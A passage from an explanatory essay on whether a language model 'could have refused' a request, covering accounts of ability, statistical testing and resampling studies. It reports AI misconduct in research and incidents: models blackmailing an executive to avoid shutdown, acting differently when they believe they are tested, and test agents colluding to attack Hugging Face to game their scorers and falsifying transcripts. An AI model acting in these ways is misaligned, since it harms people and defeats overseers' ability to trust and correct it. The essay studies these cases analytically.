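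Philosophers call an obstacle like this a mask. A glass packed with styrofoam is still fragile, meaning that it is disposed to break when struck, but the packing would keep it from breaking if someone struck it. Harding and Sharadin apply the idea to content filters. If a filter blocked all harmful outputs, the model would keep its general ability to produce them but would lack the ability in that deployment. The reference form masks the model's ability to refuse in the same way.

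Another kind of obstacle, which philosophers call a fink, removes a disposition just as it is about to operate. In their example, a fragile glass would turn to steel just before anything hit it. A chatbot would have a fink if its software replaced the model with a more compliant one as soon as a refusal seemed likely.

Masks and finks are a problem for simple conditionals because the glass is fragile even though "it would break if struck" is false. Some philosophers therefore define an ability as a disposition to do something when trying to, since a disposition can survive a mask. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, argue that these accounts still share some of the problems of Moore's analysis. Randolph Clarke objects that they leave out whether using the ability is up to you. It isn't up to you if an obstacle would stop you and neither its presence nor its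 effect is up to you. The model with the form has a general ability to refuse, but this doesn't show that it could have refused on that occasion.

Abilities also differ in the range of conditions they cover. A player who can serve only on a perfect court on a windless day has only a very limited ability to serve. Likewise, a model might refuse to write a "fake reference" but agree to write "a letter confirming my time at the company", even when the rest of the conversation makes clear that the user never worked there. The model has some ability to refuse false references, but users can get around it by wording the request differently, sometimes without meaning to.

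### What "can" holds fixed

David Lewis wrote in 1976 that he could speak Finnish, unlike an ape, because nothing about his larynx or nervous system ruled it out. He then told readers not to take him to Helsinki as their interpreter, because he couldn't speak Finnish. Both statements are true because saying that someone can do something means that doing it is compatible with certain facts, and the context determines which ones. Lewis's speaking Finnish is compatible with the facts about his anatomy, but not with those facts and the fact that he never learned the language. The linguist Angelika Kratzer developed this idea into a general theory of "can" and related words.

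Lewis's larynx and education stay the same whatever other people are talking about, and only the question changes. So the theory doesn't need to imply that whether he has an ability depends on their conversation, which one might object to.

The question of whether a language model could have refused can change without anyone noticing, because "the model" has several meanings and we hold different facts fixed for each. Suppose a company sells a chatbot that plays Max, a cheerful clerk who never turns a customer away. It runs at temperature zero, and its system prompt tells it to write any letter a customer requests. A separate filter blocks most false references but missed this one. The answer depends on which of four things "the model" refers to.

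- **The weights.** With a different system prompt, the same network would have refused. Harding and Sharadin use "the model" in this sense and treat the prompt, the sampler and any filters as background conditions. They consider this largely a convention, which makes sense because testers vary those conditions and keep the network the same.
- **The weights with their settings and system prompt.** This combination could not have refused, since it gives the letter every time. Beckers remarks that different settings give different probabilities and so effectively correspond to different language models. On that view, changing the temperature does not reveal what the same model could have done.
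- **The product.** The chatbot as a whole includes the filter, so it can refuse such requests and usually does.
- **The character.** Max, as the company describes him, could not have refused, because a clerk who turned a customer away would not fit the description. The same weights could still have produced a refusal in the voice of another character.

The answer about Max would change if the company had described him only as very keen to please. List thinks that when Martin Luther said "Here I stand; I can do no other", he meant that he was unwilling to abandon his values, not that he was incapable of acting otherwise. Similarly, a Max who hates to disappoint people might never refuse despite being able to.

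"Language model" can reasonably mean the weights when someone wants to know what a network can do under any prompt. In a complaint about a particular letter, the product is usually the better meaning, because that is what the customer used. The phrase causes trouble when someone tests one of these and draws a conclusion about another. For example, a researcher may get the bare network to refuse a prompt and then conclude that the company's chatbot could have refused it.

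### "Could have been trained to refuse"

Lewis could speak Finnish in the generous sense that he could have learned it. People sometimes say in the same sense that a language model could have refused, because a newer version does, a competitor's model does, or engineers got it to refuse after extra training. This is evidence that developers can build a model that refuses, but it doesn't show that the model that wrote the letter could have refused.

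Lewis would still have been Lewis if he had taken lessons, but if "the model" means a particular set of weights, further training produces a different model. Harding and Sharadin accept this consequence. They see no difference in kind between fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, and training a new model that starts from the old one's weights. So "the model could have been trained to refuse" means that other training would have produced another model, which would have refused. That may matter a great deal for judging the developers, but it isn't an ability of the model they released.

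Fine-tuning can still provide indirect evidence about the original model. Harding and Sharadin think that needing only a tiny amount of further training to do something suggests that a model could already do it under the right conditions. *The Master Key Hypothesis* makes a related distinction between latent capabilities, which can be brought out by a suitable prompt or by directly adjusting the network's internal activity, and absent ones, which a model can acquire only by training. If putting 20 examples of declined requests in the prompt is enough to make the model refuse requests for false references, the ability was latent, because the weights haven't changed. If engineers have to train the model on those examples, the weights have changed, and we can only infer that the original model was probably close to having the ability.

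### Four systems

The accounts differ most on unusual systems. The table shows whether, on each account, each system could have refused prompt A. The success-rate column uses the refusal rate over all requests for false references, and the last column assumes plain sampling.

| System | Moore | Harding and Sharadin | Jaster | Lewis and Kratzer, with weights, prompt and output format fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
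| A base model never trained to refuse | Yes, if anything counts as its trying | Yes, if some kind of prompt reliably brings out real refusals | Probably not | Yes, but the chance may be tiny |
| A model that refuses the same request in other words | Yes | Depends on which rewordings the test includes | Depends on how many wordings it refuses | Yes, but the chance may be tiny |
| A model whose output format allows only a filled-in form | No | In general yes, in this deployment no | Yes without the form, no with it | No |
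| A model that refuses once in a million runs | Yes, but Lehrer's objection applies | Only if it does better under other conditions | No | Yes |

A base model has only been pretrained, but its training text includes many refusals. If someone gives it a transcript in which a clerk writes honest references and declines to write false ones, it may well continue the transcript with the clerk doing the same. Harding and Sharadin suggest that examples in a prompt work partly by getting a model to attempt the intended task, so on their account this could be enough for the ability to refuse. It isn't enough on the success-rate account, because hardly any requests come with such a transcript.

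The behavioural test has difficulty with the model that refuses other wordings. If a tester starts from a wording that the model refuses and changes it to the wording of prompt A, the model will write the letter. If that rewording counts as irrelevant, the original refusal wasn't directed at declining false references and may have been a reaction to a word such as "fake". If the tester tries only milder rewordings, the same refusal passes the test. The success-rate account handles this case better, since we can report the share of wordings that the model refuses.

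The form is the only system with a definite no in the last column. Almost any reply is possible under plain sampling, so unless something blocks a refusal, "the model could have refused" is nearly as uninformative in this sense as it is on the chance reading without a threshold.

A model that refuses once in a million runs is the hardest to judge, because its refusals might be flukes or might come from an ability it rarely uses. Harding and Sharadin describe an imaginary system, UNIFORM, that picks every token at random with equal probability. They think almost no claims about its abilities are true, although it could in principle produce any text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it would produce a particular four-token refusal about once in 10²⁰ attempts. A model that refuses once in a million runs does so far more often than that, so something in its network must make refusal more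 likely, but this still doesn't amount to being able to refuse.

Changing the conditions would help to tell whether the model is able to refuse or did so only by chance. A tester could add "Decline requests for false references" to the system prompt and then send both honest and dishonest requests. If the model now refuses 99% of the dishonest requests and still writes the honest letters, it was able to refuse all along, but almost never did so under prompt A. If it still refuses only once in a million runs whatever the prompt, its refusals are chance, like the darts player's one bullseye.

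## Tests of counterfactual claims

An engineer who wants to know whether a chatbot could have refused to write the false reference learns very little by sending prompt A once more and getting another letter. A useful test takes more planning:

1. Decide which reading is at issue. Reruns of prompt A test the chance reading, and runs of prompt B test the claim about the landlord. A claim about ability needs many different requests. Reruns can't settle the deterministic reading, because people who agree about everything the program does can still disagree about whether it had alternatives.
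2. Fix the model version and the settings, including the system prompt. Companies sometimes update the model behind a product without changing the product's name, so last month's chatbot may no longer be there to test.
3. Define refusal before reading any replies, including how to count a letter that follows a warning, and have a second judge label some of the replies.
4. Choose what to compare the original prompt with, and keep everything else the same.
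5. Run each prompt many times, always in a new conversation, and alternate between the prompts. If the engineer ran prompt A on Monday and prompt B on Friday, she could mistake the effect of an update on Wednesday for the effect of the landlord.
6. Report the number of refusals, the number of runs and the uncertainty.

At temperature zero, repeated runs differ only because of small rounding effects, so an engineer would learn more by rewording the prompt than by repeating it.

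### How much the counts show

Suppose a researcher runs a prompt 60 times and never gets a refusal. If the chance of refusal on each run is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)⁶⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.049. If p were any higher, she would see at least one refusal in 60 runs more than 95% of the time, so statisticians call 4.9% the 95% upper bound. Her result is still compatible with a model that refuses this prompt one time in 25.

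Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same bound. Lowering the bound to one in a thousand takes about 3,000 runs without a refusal. So reruns can show that refusals are rare, but not that they are impossible. To show that, the engineer would have to find something that blocks them, such as a top-p cut-off or a form with fixed fields.

Now suppose she runs prompts A and B 100 times each and gets 20 refusals and 50 refusals. The refusal rates differ by 30 percentage points. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would typically vary by luck, is

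√(0.2 × 0.8 / 100 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 100) ≈ 0.064.

The 95% interval for the difference, 1.96 standard errors either way, is about 17 to 43 points. Luck is therefore a poor explanation of the difference, but the size of the difference is still quite uncertain. She would need about 630 runs of each prompt to narrow the interval to 5 points either way.

The interval accounts only for random variation in sampling, not for a judge mislabeling replies or a prompt being oddly worded. The 30 points also aren't the share of letters that would have become refusals, because that share depends on whether we hold the sampler's original draw fixed.

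Testers can also mislead themselves by trying many edits. If someone tries 20 edits that have no effect and computes a 95% interval for each, there is a 64% chance that at least one interval will exclude zero. Anyone who reports only the edit with that interval will seem to have found a cause of refusal. Testers can avoid this by reporting how many edits they tried, or by running the promising one again with new samples.

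### Changing the prompt

Prompt B adds one fact to prompt A. If the engineer had also changed "employment reference" to "fake employment reference", she couldn't have told whether the model was reacting to the landlord or to the word "fake".

Besides adding a fact, even a single extra sentence makes the prompt longer and moves the request further from the end. She can check for this with a neutral edit, such as a sentence saying that the letter will go in a blue folder. If the model refuses this version 30 times in 100, the landlord detail accounts for only 20 of the 30 points, with an interval of about 7 to 33, and adding any sentence at all may account for the rest.

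Choosing the wording is harder when the claim is vague. "The model would have refused if the user had asked differently" doesn't specify a wording, so one rewritten prompt can't test it. Suppose the engineer writes five versions of prompt B, runs each 20 times, and gets 4, 8, 10, 12 and 16 refusals, or 50 in 100 as before. Treating the runs as 100 repeats of one prompt gives an interval of 40% to 60%. But she wants to know about wordings in general and has tried only five, which gave very different results. Treating the five rates as a small sample of possible wordings gives an interval of 22% to 78%. Thousands more runs of the same five would still leave it at roughly 25% to 75%, so she needs more wordings to narrow it further.

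A better design uses each wording twice, once with the landlord and once without. Some wordings will produce more refusals than others, but the wording affects both versions, so most of its effect cancels out when she subtracts one refusal rate from the other.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) changed a single detail of this kind in a hiring task. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, whether to interview a candidate for a mid-level IT job. They kept the résumé the same but varied the candidate's name, using names typical of Black women, Black men, White women and White men. They focused on eight prompts to which the model gave both yes and no answers, with an average of 46% yes, and collected 500 answers for each combination of résumé and name.

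Since the researchers chose the name, a reliable difference in answers between names must be caused by the name. The model almost never mentions ethnicity or gender in its reasoning, so nobody could have found the effect by reading a single answer. The results apply to borderline cases, because the researchers left out prompts that always got the same answer.

The researchers also looked at how the name affected the model's decision. Sentences that pushed the model towards an interview appeared somewhat more often for Black women than for White men (the correlation was 0.25). On average, the presence or absence of particular kinds of sentence accounted for 77.5% of the name's effect. That figure is weaker evidence than the comparison of names, because the researchers set the name but the model produced the sentences, so some other difference in its reasoning might explain both the sentences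 and the decision.

### Comparing runs by what the model wrote

The same problem affects a well-known result about blackmail. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic placed models from several developers in fictional companies, gave them harmless business goals, and then threatened to replace them or gave the company new aims that conflicted with those goals. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* reports that models from every developer sometimes blackmailed people or leaked secrets when nothing else would prevent their replacement or achieve their goals. In one scenario, a model learns from emails that the man about to shut it down is having an affair. Fortune (2025) gives blackmail rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1.

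In a further experiment, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to work out whether it was in a test or a real deployment before it acted. Claude blackmailed 55% of the time when it concluded that the scenario was real and 6.5% of the time when it concluded that it was an evaluation, according to the researchers' figures, which the blogger Zvi quotes in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*.

The instruction was the same in all these runs, and Claude's own statement determined which group a run fell into. Whatever led Claude to that statement may also have led it to blackmail or to hold back, so the runs don't establish that it would usually have held back if it had believed it was in a test.

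A model could produce almost the published figures even if changing its stated conclusion about whether the situation is real would not change how often it blackmails. In an invented example, the model begins half its runs by remarking how conveniently the emails fit together. In these runs, it concludes 97% of the time that this is a test, and blackmails 5% of the time whatever it concluded. In the other half, it takes the emails at face value, concludes 97% of the time that the situation is real, and blackmails 57% of the time whatever it concluded. Sorting all the runs by conclusion gives blackmail rates of about 55% in the "real" group and 7% in the "test" group.

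There is no evidence that Claude works this way, and it would not be surprising if its conclusion about whether a scenario is a test did affect its behavior. Researchers could check by stating in some prompts that the scenario is a test, putting a neutral statement in others, and comparing the model's behavior, though the statement might not change the model's conclusion. They could also stop the model just before it gives its conclusion, sample many continuations from that point, and compare those that conclude "test" with those that conclude "real". The earlier reasoning is the same in all of them, so it can't explain any difference in behavior between the two groups.

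Anthropic changed the scenario when it varied whether the model faced replacement or a conflict over goals. The researchers Zvi quotes say that getting models to blackmail anyone took effort, and that the team kept adding details to the story. The chief executive became unreachable, colleagues had already failed to change the decision, and the deadline was close. The researchers say each detail mattered, but showing how much would require versions of the story that differ only in that detail.

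These details were meant to close off other options. Fortune says the experiment left the model two real choices, to accept replacement or attempt blackmail. The researchers also recognised that the set-up was artificial. The programmer Simon Willison quotes their remark that the prompts put many important pieces of information right next to each other. A high rate of blackmail in this set-up is therefore weak evidence about what the same model would do in an ordinary office, where it could wait or ask someone.

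The rates are also out of date because they come from 2025 models. Anthropic has since run further simulations on newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In some of these simulations, a user makes a harmful request, which is closer to the case of the false reference.

### Cutting a transcript

An agent may work on a task for hours and at some point become very unlikely to refuse. A tester can find that point in a particular transcript by cutting the transcript off at successive places, having the model continue many times from each one, and counting the refusals. Rerunning the task from the beginning can't locate it.

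In an invented example, an agent answering a company's mail receives a request for a false reference and eventually writes the letter. A tester draws 100 continuations from each of three points.

| Where the transcript stops | Chance of refusal | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has read the request | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.31 to 0.50 |
| It has searched the staff records and not found the applicant | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.26 to 0.45 |
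| It has written "I'll draft the letter now and check the details later" | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 to 0.11 |

The fall from 0.40 to 0.35 could easily be chance, since the 95% interval for the change runs from a rise of 8 points to a fall of 18. The next fall is 30 points, with an interval of 20 to 40, so something between the second and third cuts made refusal much less likely. If the agent wrote several sentences there, the tester can cut between them to find out which one caused the fall.

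On the chance reading, the agent could have refused both when it read the request and after it searched the records. Once it had decided to draft first and check later, it had only a small chance of refusing. Someone who wants to prevent such letters might therefore have the agent check the details before drafting.

The chance of refusal must fall somewhere in every transcript that ends with the letter, because it is zero by the end. We learn something only from where it falls and how suddenly. The chance at any point must also equal the average of the chances after each possible continuation, weighted by how likely each continuation is. If it is 0.35 and some continuations lower it to 0.05, others must raise it above 0.35. The tester picked this transcript because it ended in a letter, so the fall isn't surprising.

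For an agent, the tester must also restore the files, emails and anything else the agent could use to their state at each cut. Otherwise the continuations start from a situation that the agent was never in. Running them in a simulation is usually safest, since the agent will send the letter in some of them.

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) applied this method to individual tokens. They tested GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on seven standard tasks. For each question, they had the model write one answer. At each token of that answer, they substituted each of the other tokens the model was reasonably likely to have picked and had the model finish the text many times. A language model then extracted the final answer from each completion. To combine the results, they weighted each answer by how likely the model was to reach it.

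In one example, the model had to name an actress. Continuations from the first part of its answer ended with the correct name, Robin Tunney, more often than with any other. Around the 34th token this suddenly changed, and nearly all continuations ended with the wrong name, Mia Sara. The original answer had always used the most likely next token, but this led it away from the most likely final answer. The same could happen with refusals, so a model that complies at temperature zero might still refuse more often than not when it samples.

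Bigelow and colleagues call a token like this a forking token. They found many, including some punctuation marks, and used a statistical test to detect sudden changes instead of judging graphs by eye. The tasks were mostly ordinary questions with definite answers, and GPT-3.5 is several years old, so the results don't show how often a refusal depends on a single token in current models. But they show that a model can give its final answer with near certainty even though a different earlier token would have led to another answer.

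### Sentences that change the outcome

Macar and colleagues used the same approach on whole sentences. They gave an adapted version of the blackmail scenario to four reasoning models (two versions of Qwen, one of Llama, and DeepSeek-R1), which write out a chain of thought before they act. For each model, they collected 20 chains of thought that had ended in blackmail, then sampled 100 continuations at every sentence. A judge model sorted the results into six kinds, including explicit blackmail, whistleblowing, a professional appeal and acceptance.

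To measure a sentence's effect, the researchers compared outcomes when the model wrote it with outcomes when the model wrote something with a different meaning at that point. But models often come back to an idea. If resampling removes the sentence "I have leverage over Kyle" and the model writes much the same thing two sentences later, the outcome may not change, and the idea will look less important than it was. The researchers therefore resampled again whenever the idea reappeared, and they call the number of rounds it took to get rid of it the sentence's resilience. They then measured the effect using only the continuations in which the idea never returned.

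Without the extra step, all kinds of sentence seemed about equally important. With it, sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect, for example one proposing an email to Kyle, the executive in the story, about exposing his affair. Statements about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations," had almost no effect and were the easiest to remove, usually after one to four rounds.

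The researchers report effects as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical. The divergence for self-preservation statements was about 0.001 to 0.003. With only two outcomes, changing the chance of one from 50% to about 53% or 54% would give a similar figure. For comparison, the difference in the chance of refusal between prompts A and B gives about 0.2.

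The results count against the claim that the model would not have blackmailed Kyle if it hadn't thought about survival, at least if thinking about survival means writing a sentence about it. They are weaker evidence about whether the model blackmailed him because it wanted to survive. The emails announcing the shutdown stayed in the prompt throughout, so the model could have responded to the threat without writing about it. Macar and colleagues present the results as a null finding and accept that what a network represents internally may differ from what it writes. Testing the effect of the threat itself would require a version of the emails without the shutdown.

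The researchers also tested a common shortcut, inserting a prewritten sentence into the chain of thought. They chose sentences that might discourage blackmail or whistleblowing, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. They wrote some themselves and took others from other models or from the same model in a different context. Most of these insertions hardly changed how often the model went ahead with the blackmail or whistleblowing. The researchers then had the model generate many next sentences and kept those with the intended meaning. These had much larger effects, and in some cases the blackmail or whistleblowing stopped altogether.

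Inserting sentences into a model's reasoning is a misleading test because the model was unlikely to write them at that point. They often don't fit the reasoning around them, and the model tends to continue as if they weren't there or return to its earlier course. A model might often stop when ethical doubt arises from its own reasoning, yet continue when a tester inserts "But this would be wrong". The tester might then wrongly conclude that ethical doubt makes no difference to the model.

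The researchers also looked at the text just after each insertion in the blackmail scenario.

| Source of the sentence | No effect on nearby text | Acknowledged only | Plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model | 26.1% | 9.7% | 64.2% |
| Written by hand | 24.5% | 10.7% | 64.7% |
| Same model, different context | 27.6% | 10.3% | 62.0% |
| Resampled at that point | 11.4% | 21.1% | 67.4% |

The model ignored the resampled sentences less often than inserted ones, but changed its immediate plan only slightly more often. Since the final outcomes differed much more, many of the changes that followed an inserted sentence probably didn't last.

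The larger effect may also have another cause. A doubtful sentence that the model writes itself may contain more than doubt, such as a decision to contact the board instead. The filter would keep that sentence because it expresses doubt, even though the new plan may be what prevents the blackmail. Resampling therefore measures the effect of the doubtful sentences the model naturally writes, which isn't quite the effect of doubt alone. It also works only if the model sometimes writes such sentences at that point.

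Inserting a sentence into an agent's notes is sometimes the right test. For example, an operator who is considering adding an automatic reminder to the notes can insert that reminder and see what happens. Changing a user's prompt doesn't raise the question of whether the model would have written the new text, because the model doesn't write the prompt. But the changed prompt should still be something a user might plausibly write.

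In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a smaller DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint toward a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", and ran each version 100 times. They picked 40 questions for which the hint raised the chance of that wrong answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they chose a chain of thought that ended with the wrong answer but never mentioned the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt, cut the chain of thought off at each sentence in turn, and had the model continue 100 times from each cut.

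The more of the hinted reasoning the model received, the more often it chose the wrong answer, even though the hint was gone. The word "Wait", which often comes before a correction, was also 30% less common when the model had seen the hint. The rate of wrong answers usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible, so a search for the one sentence that changed the outcome may fail. In the example of the agent, the chance of refusal could have fallen gradually from 0.40 to 0.05 over fifty sentences.

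The researchers selected those 40 questions because the hints had a large effect on them, so the results can't be used to estimate how strong such hints usually are. In earlier work they cite, more than 80% of hints failed to change the model's response. Some of the 40 questions may also have qualified by luck. If the model has a 50% chance of giving an answer with or without the hint, 100 runs of each version will produce a rise of 10 points about 8% of the time.

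### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did, mainly from messages and about 1,300 transcripts. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

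OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages on an improvised board. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way, and they were looking for ways to fool the program that would score them. They hoped to find information about that program at Hugging Face, and about 700 agents took part in the attack on it. Of the 533 agents that were active on the board in the main period and had been there for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in, though some may have taken part only briefly.

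At most 53 of the 533 agents didn't quickly join the attack. The investigators describe just one that decided to stay out entirely, after it concluded that what another agent was doing was malicious. Another continued the attack but avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk. An agent vetoed another's proposal to email the owner of a dataset, which it considered social engineering, and the other agent complied. The investigators think the agent that objected probably joined the attack anyway. The rest of the 53 didn't necessarily refuse. Some may have stopped running, and Wijk and colleagues mention that a small fraction of agents stayed focused on their own tasks.

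At least one agent declined, which shows that an agent in this general situation could end up refusing. It doesn't show that the others could have refused in the sense of the chance reading, which concerns a particular agent with its own model, prompt and history. The 533 agents had different tasks and computing budgets, and they had read different messages by the time they learned of the attack. The one that declined may have seen something that made the malice unusually obvious.

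About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model that the report calls HPIM, and about 5% were GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI searched for transcripts of agents that had used the board and found 1,074 from HPIM and 122 from Sol. If the percentages apply to all 700 attackers, roughly 62% of the HPIM agents and 29% of the Sol agents took part. Sol may have been more inclined to refuse, but the two models may also have started at different times or had different tasks, and an agent that stopped running before the attack had no chance to join. Testing whether Sol was more inclined to refuse would require putting both models in the same situations.

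The agents also influenced one another. One reasoned that the attack was outside the scope of its task, but then noted that the task was impossible and added, "peers doing it. We should continue." A 90% joining rate across 533 independent runs of one prompt would be accurate to within about 3 percentage points. But these agents read each other's messages, so the episode is in some ways closer to a single run than to 533 independent ones. One persuasive post early on might have brought in hundreds of agents, and a clear objection at the same moment might have kept many of them out.

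The reasons the agents gave don't show why they joined. Software labelled the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. By those labels, 97 had expressed an interest in getting information about the scoring program and 21 in helping other agents. The sample included no agents that stayed out, and they may have been just as interested in the scoring program. The self-preservation statements in the blackmail study are another reason for caution, since a model can write down a reason that has little effect on what it does.

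A controlled rerun would start from a transcript cut just before an agent first read about the attack. Testers would recreate the agent's environment in a simulation and sample perhaps 100 continuations. They would then repeat this with the other agents' invitations removed, with neutral messages in their place, and with one message objecting to the attack. Doing this for many agents would show how the chance of declining varied between them and how much it depended on the other agents' messages.

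Nobody can currently do this for most of the agents. The investigators had no access to HPIM, and OpenAI said it had deactivated the model and restricted its own researchers' access to it. Most of the transcripts also have small gaps, and agents had falsified parts of about 7% of them, so a tester couldn't always restore what an agent had seen. METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved in such incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Testers could already try the experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. But OpenAI had switched off its filters for hacking during the July tests, so the public version might decline where the July agents went ahead, or a filter might stop it.

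## Models' statements about what they would have done

Suppose the user returns to the chatbot that wrote the false reference and asks whether it could have refused. It might reply "I could have refused" or "I would have refused if you had told me about the landlord." On the chance reading, the first reply is true after almost any output a model samples, so a model can get it right without any information about itself. The second is a claim about how the model would respond to prompt B, which someone can check.

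### What such a statement can rest on

When the model answers, its input includes the request, the letter and the new question. The model can also draw on general knowledge, since its training text probably included many accounts of chatbots refusing to help with fraud. An outsider can use both sources. If the user pasted the transcript into another company's model and asked what the first one would have done, that model could give much the same answer for the same reasons.

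The transcript alone is often enough to predict what a model would have done. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 transcripts from Gemma 3 27B and asked whether particular changes to the prompt would change Gemma's behaviour. Opus was right about 73% of the time.

A third possible source is privileged access, a way of knowing your own states that other people don't have. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which you can notice without observing your behaviour. A language model would have similar access if its answer depended on its internal state in a way that no outsider with the same text could match.

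When the network processes the transcript, its internal state at the end of prompt A is the same as it was just before it wrote the letter. The 0.2 chance of refusal follows from that state, and the model could use the state in its answer, but it doesn't have to. There is no such state for prompt B, which nobody has sent, so the model would have to work out what it would do.

The model has no record of the random draw, because the sampler returns only the chosen token. Some of the draws that produce the letter for prompt A would have produced a refusal for prompt B, and others a different letter, but all of them leave the same transcript and the same probability of each answer to the user's question. An engineer who had logged the draw could tell which case occurred. Without that log, the model's statement "I would have refused" can at best reflect the probability that it would have refused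 prompt B.

### Checking the statement

There are two ways to test whether a model knows what it would have done. A tester can show it a changed version of the original prompt and ask whether it would refuse, or ask it to propose a change that would make it refuse. Either way, the tester then sends the changed prompt in a fresh conversation and compares the reply with the prediction.

When replies are random, a yes-or-no prediction isn't enough. The model refuses prompt B half the time, so "I would have refused" matches a single fresh run half the time, and so does "I would not have refused". The tester should ask for a probability and compare it with the refusal rate over many runs. (Beckers's proposal to score models' statements against fresh runs works this way.) If the model predicts a probability p and the true chance is r, a common measure of error is the squared difference between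 p and the outcome, which is 1 for a refusal and 0 for anything else. On average this comes to

r(1 − r) + (p − r)².

The first term comes from the randomness of the replies, so no predictor can reduce it. For prompt B, it is 0.25. A prediction of 0.9 adds 0.16, and a prediction of 0.5 adds nothing.

A model's predictions can also be right on average but miss the effect of mentioning the landlord. If it predicts a 0.35 probability of refusal for both prompts, that matches its average refusal rate over an equal mix of the two, but implies that mentioning the landlord makes no difference. The tester should therefore ask for both probabilities and compare the predicted difference with the real one, which is 30 percentage points.

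### Changes that models propose

Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, asked seven open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to revise a text so that their own answer would change to a given target. Researchers call the revised text a self-generated counterfactual explanation. The tasks included judging whether film reviews were positive and solving school maths problems. At temperature zero, 42% to 99% of the revised reviews produced the target answer, depending on the model, but only 0% to 13% of the revised maths problems did.

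In one maths problem, Llama 3.1 70B correctly worked out that a box weighed 16 pounds. Asked to revise the problem so that its answer would be 25, it changed one number. The correct answer to the new problem was 22, and the model answered 26.

These results are only weak evidence about self-knowledge, because anyone can turn a glowing review into a hostile one, and revising a maths problem so that its answer is 25 mainly requires arithmetic. But they show why the check needs a fresh conversation. A 24-billion-parameter Mistral model gave the target answer to 86% of its revised maths problems when the earlier exchange was still in the input, and to none of them in a fresh conversation. The earlier exchange included the target, which may have prompted the model to give it.

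In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) also measured whether the proposed changes were larger than necessary. They asked seven models, including GPT-4.1 and o3, to predict people's incomes, house prices or heart disease from two to four facts. Each task had fewer than 2,000 possible inputs, so they could get a model's answer to every input and find the smallest change that would flip a given answer.

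When the researchers asked models only for a change that would flip their answer, the proposed change usually worked but was far larger than necessary. In 46% of the cases where o3 had to describe a house that it would price above $1.5 million, it chose the largest house allowed, with four floors, four bathrooms, five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models usually changed too little. On the income task, the share of changes that worked fell from 97% to 36% on average. Across the three tasks, models asked for the smallest change found it only 15% of the time.

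Inconsistent answers don't seem to explain the failures. When the researchers reworded the income task 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of the changes that had failed still failed under every wording. They also told a version of DeepSeek-R1 to predict its own answers while it searched for a change, but its success rate on house prices rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

In the reference example, "I would have refused if you had told me you were planning a robbery" is like proposing the largest house. It is probably true but reveals little about where the model starts to refuse. The claim about the landlord would be more informative, but these results suggest that models are often wrong about small changes.

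### Predicting refusals

In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) tested whether four models could predict their own refusals. He wrote each of 300 requests, ranging from safe to clearly harmful, in three wordings. He asked the models whether they would refuse, then sent them the same requests in fresh conversations. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, grouped by how often the model actually refused the request.

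| Refusal rate | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 93.8 | 98.8 | 96.4 | 68.7 |
| 20–40% | 75.0 | 77.8 | 66.0 | 55.6 |
| 60–80% | 75.0 | 78.8 | 69.1 | 66.7 |
| 80–100% | 100 | 96.5 | 95.8 | 98.9 |
| All requests | 93.0 | 95.7 | 88.9 | 80.0 |

The high overall figures come mostly from requests that the model always refused or always granted. Prompt A, with its 0.2 chance of refusal, is closer to the mixed cases, which the model sometimes refused and sometimes granted. Each request got three replies, so a mixed case normally had one or two refusals. Guessing the more common reply to each mixed request would be right two-thirds of the time, and GPT-5.2 did about that well. The two Claude models did somewhat better, though each had fewer than 40 mixed requests.

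Some models erred mainly by predicting refusals that didn't happen. Claude Sonnet 4 made this mistake 60 times and wrongly predicted compliance only three times. Llama's low score also came largely from the same mistake. When such a model claims that it would have refused, the claim is weaker evidence than the model's overall accuracy suggests.

Gondil concludes that models' behaviour is rarely ambiguous, because almost no requests had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%. But three replies per request can't produce a rate in that range, so he would have needed to run each request many more times to test this. He also didn't ask an outside model to predict the same refusals. Most people could guess that a chatbot will explain how vaccines work and won't explain how to build a bomb, so a model's accurate predictions of its own refusals don't show that it has privileged access.

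### Privileged access or a good guess

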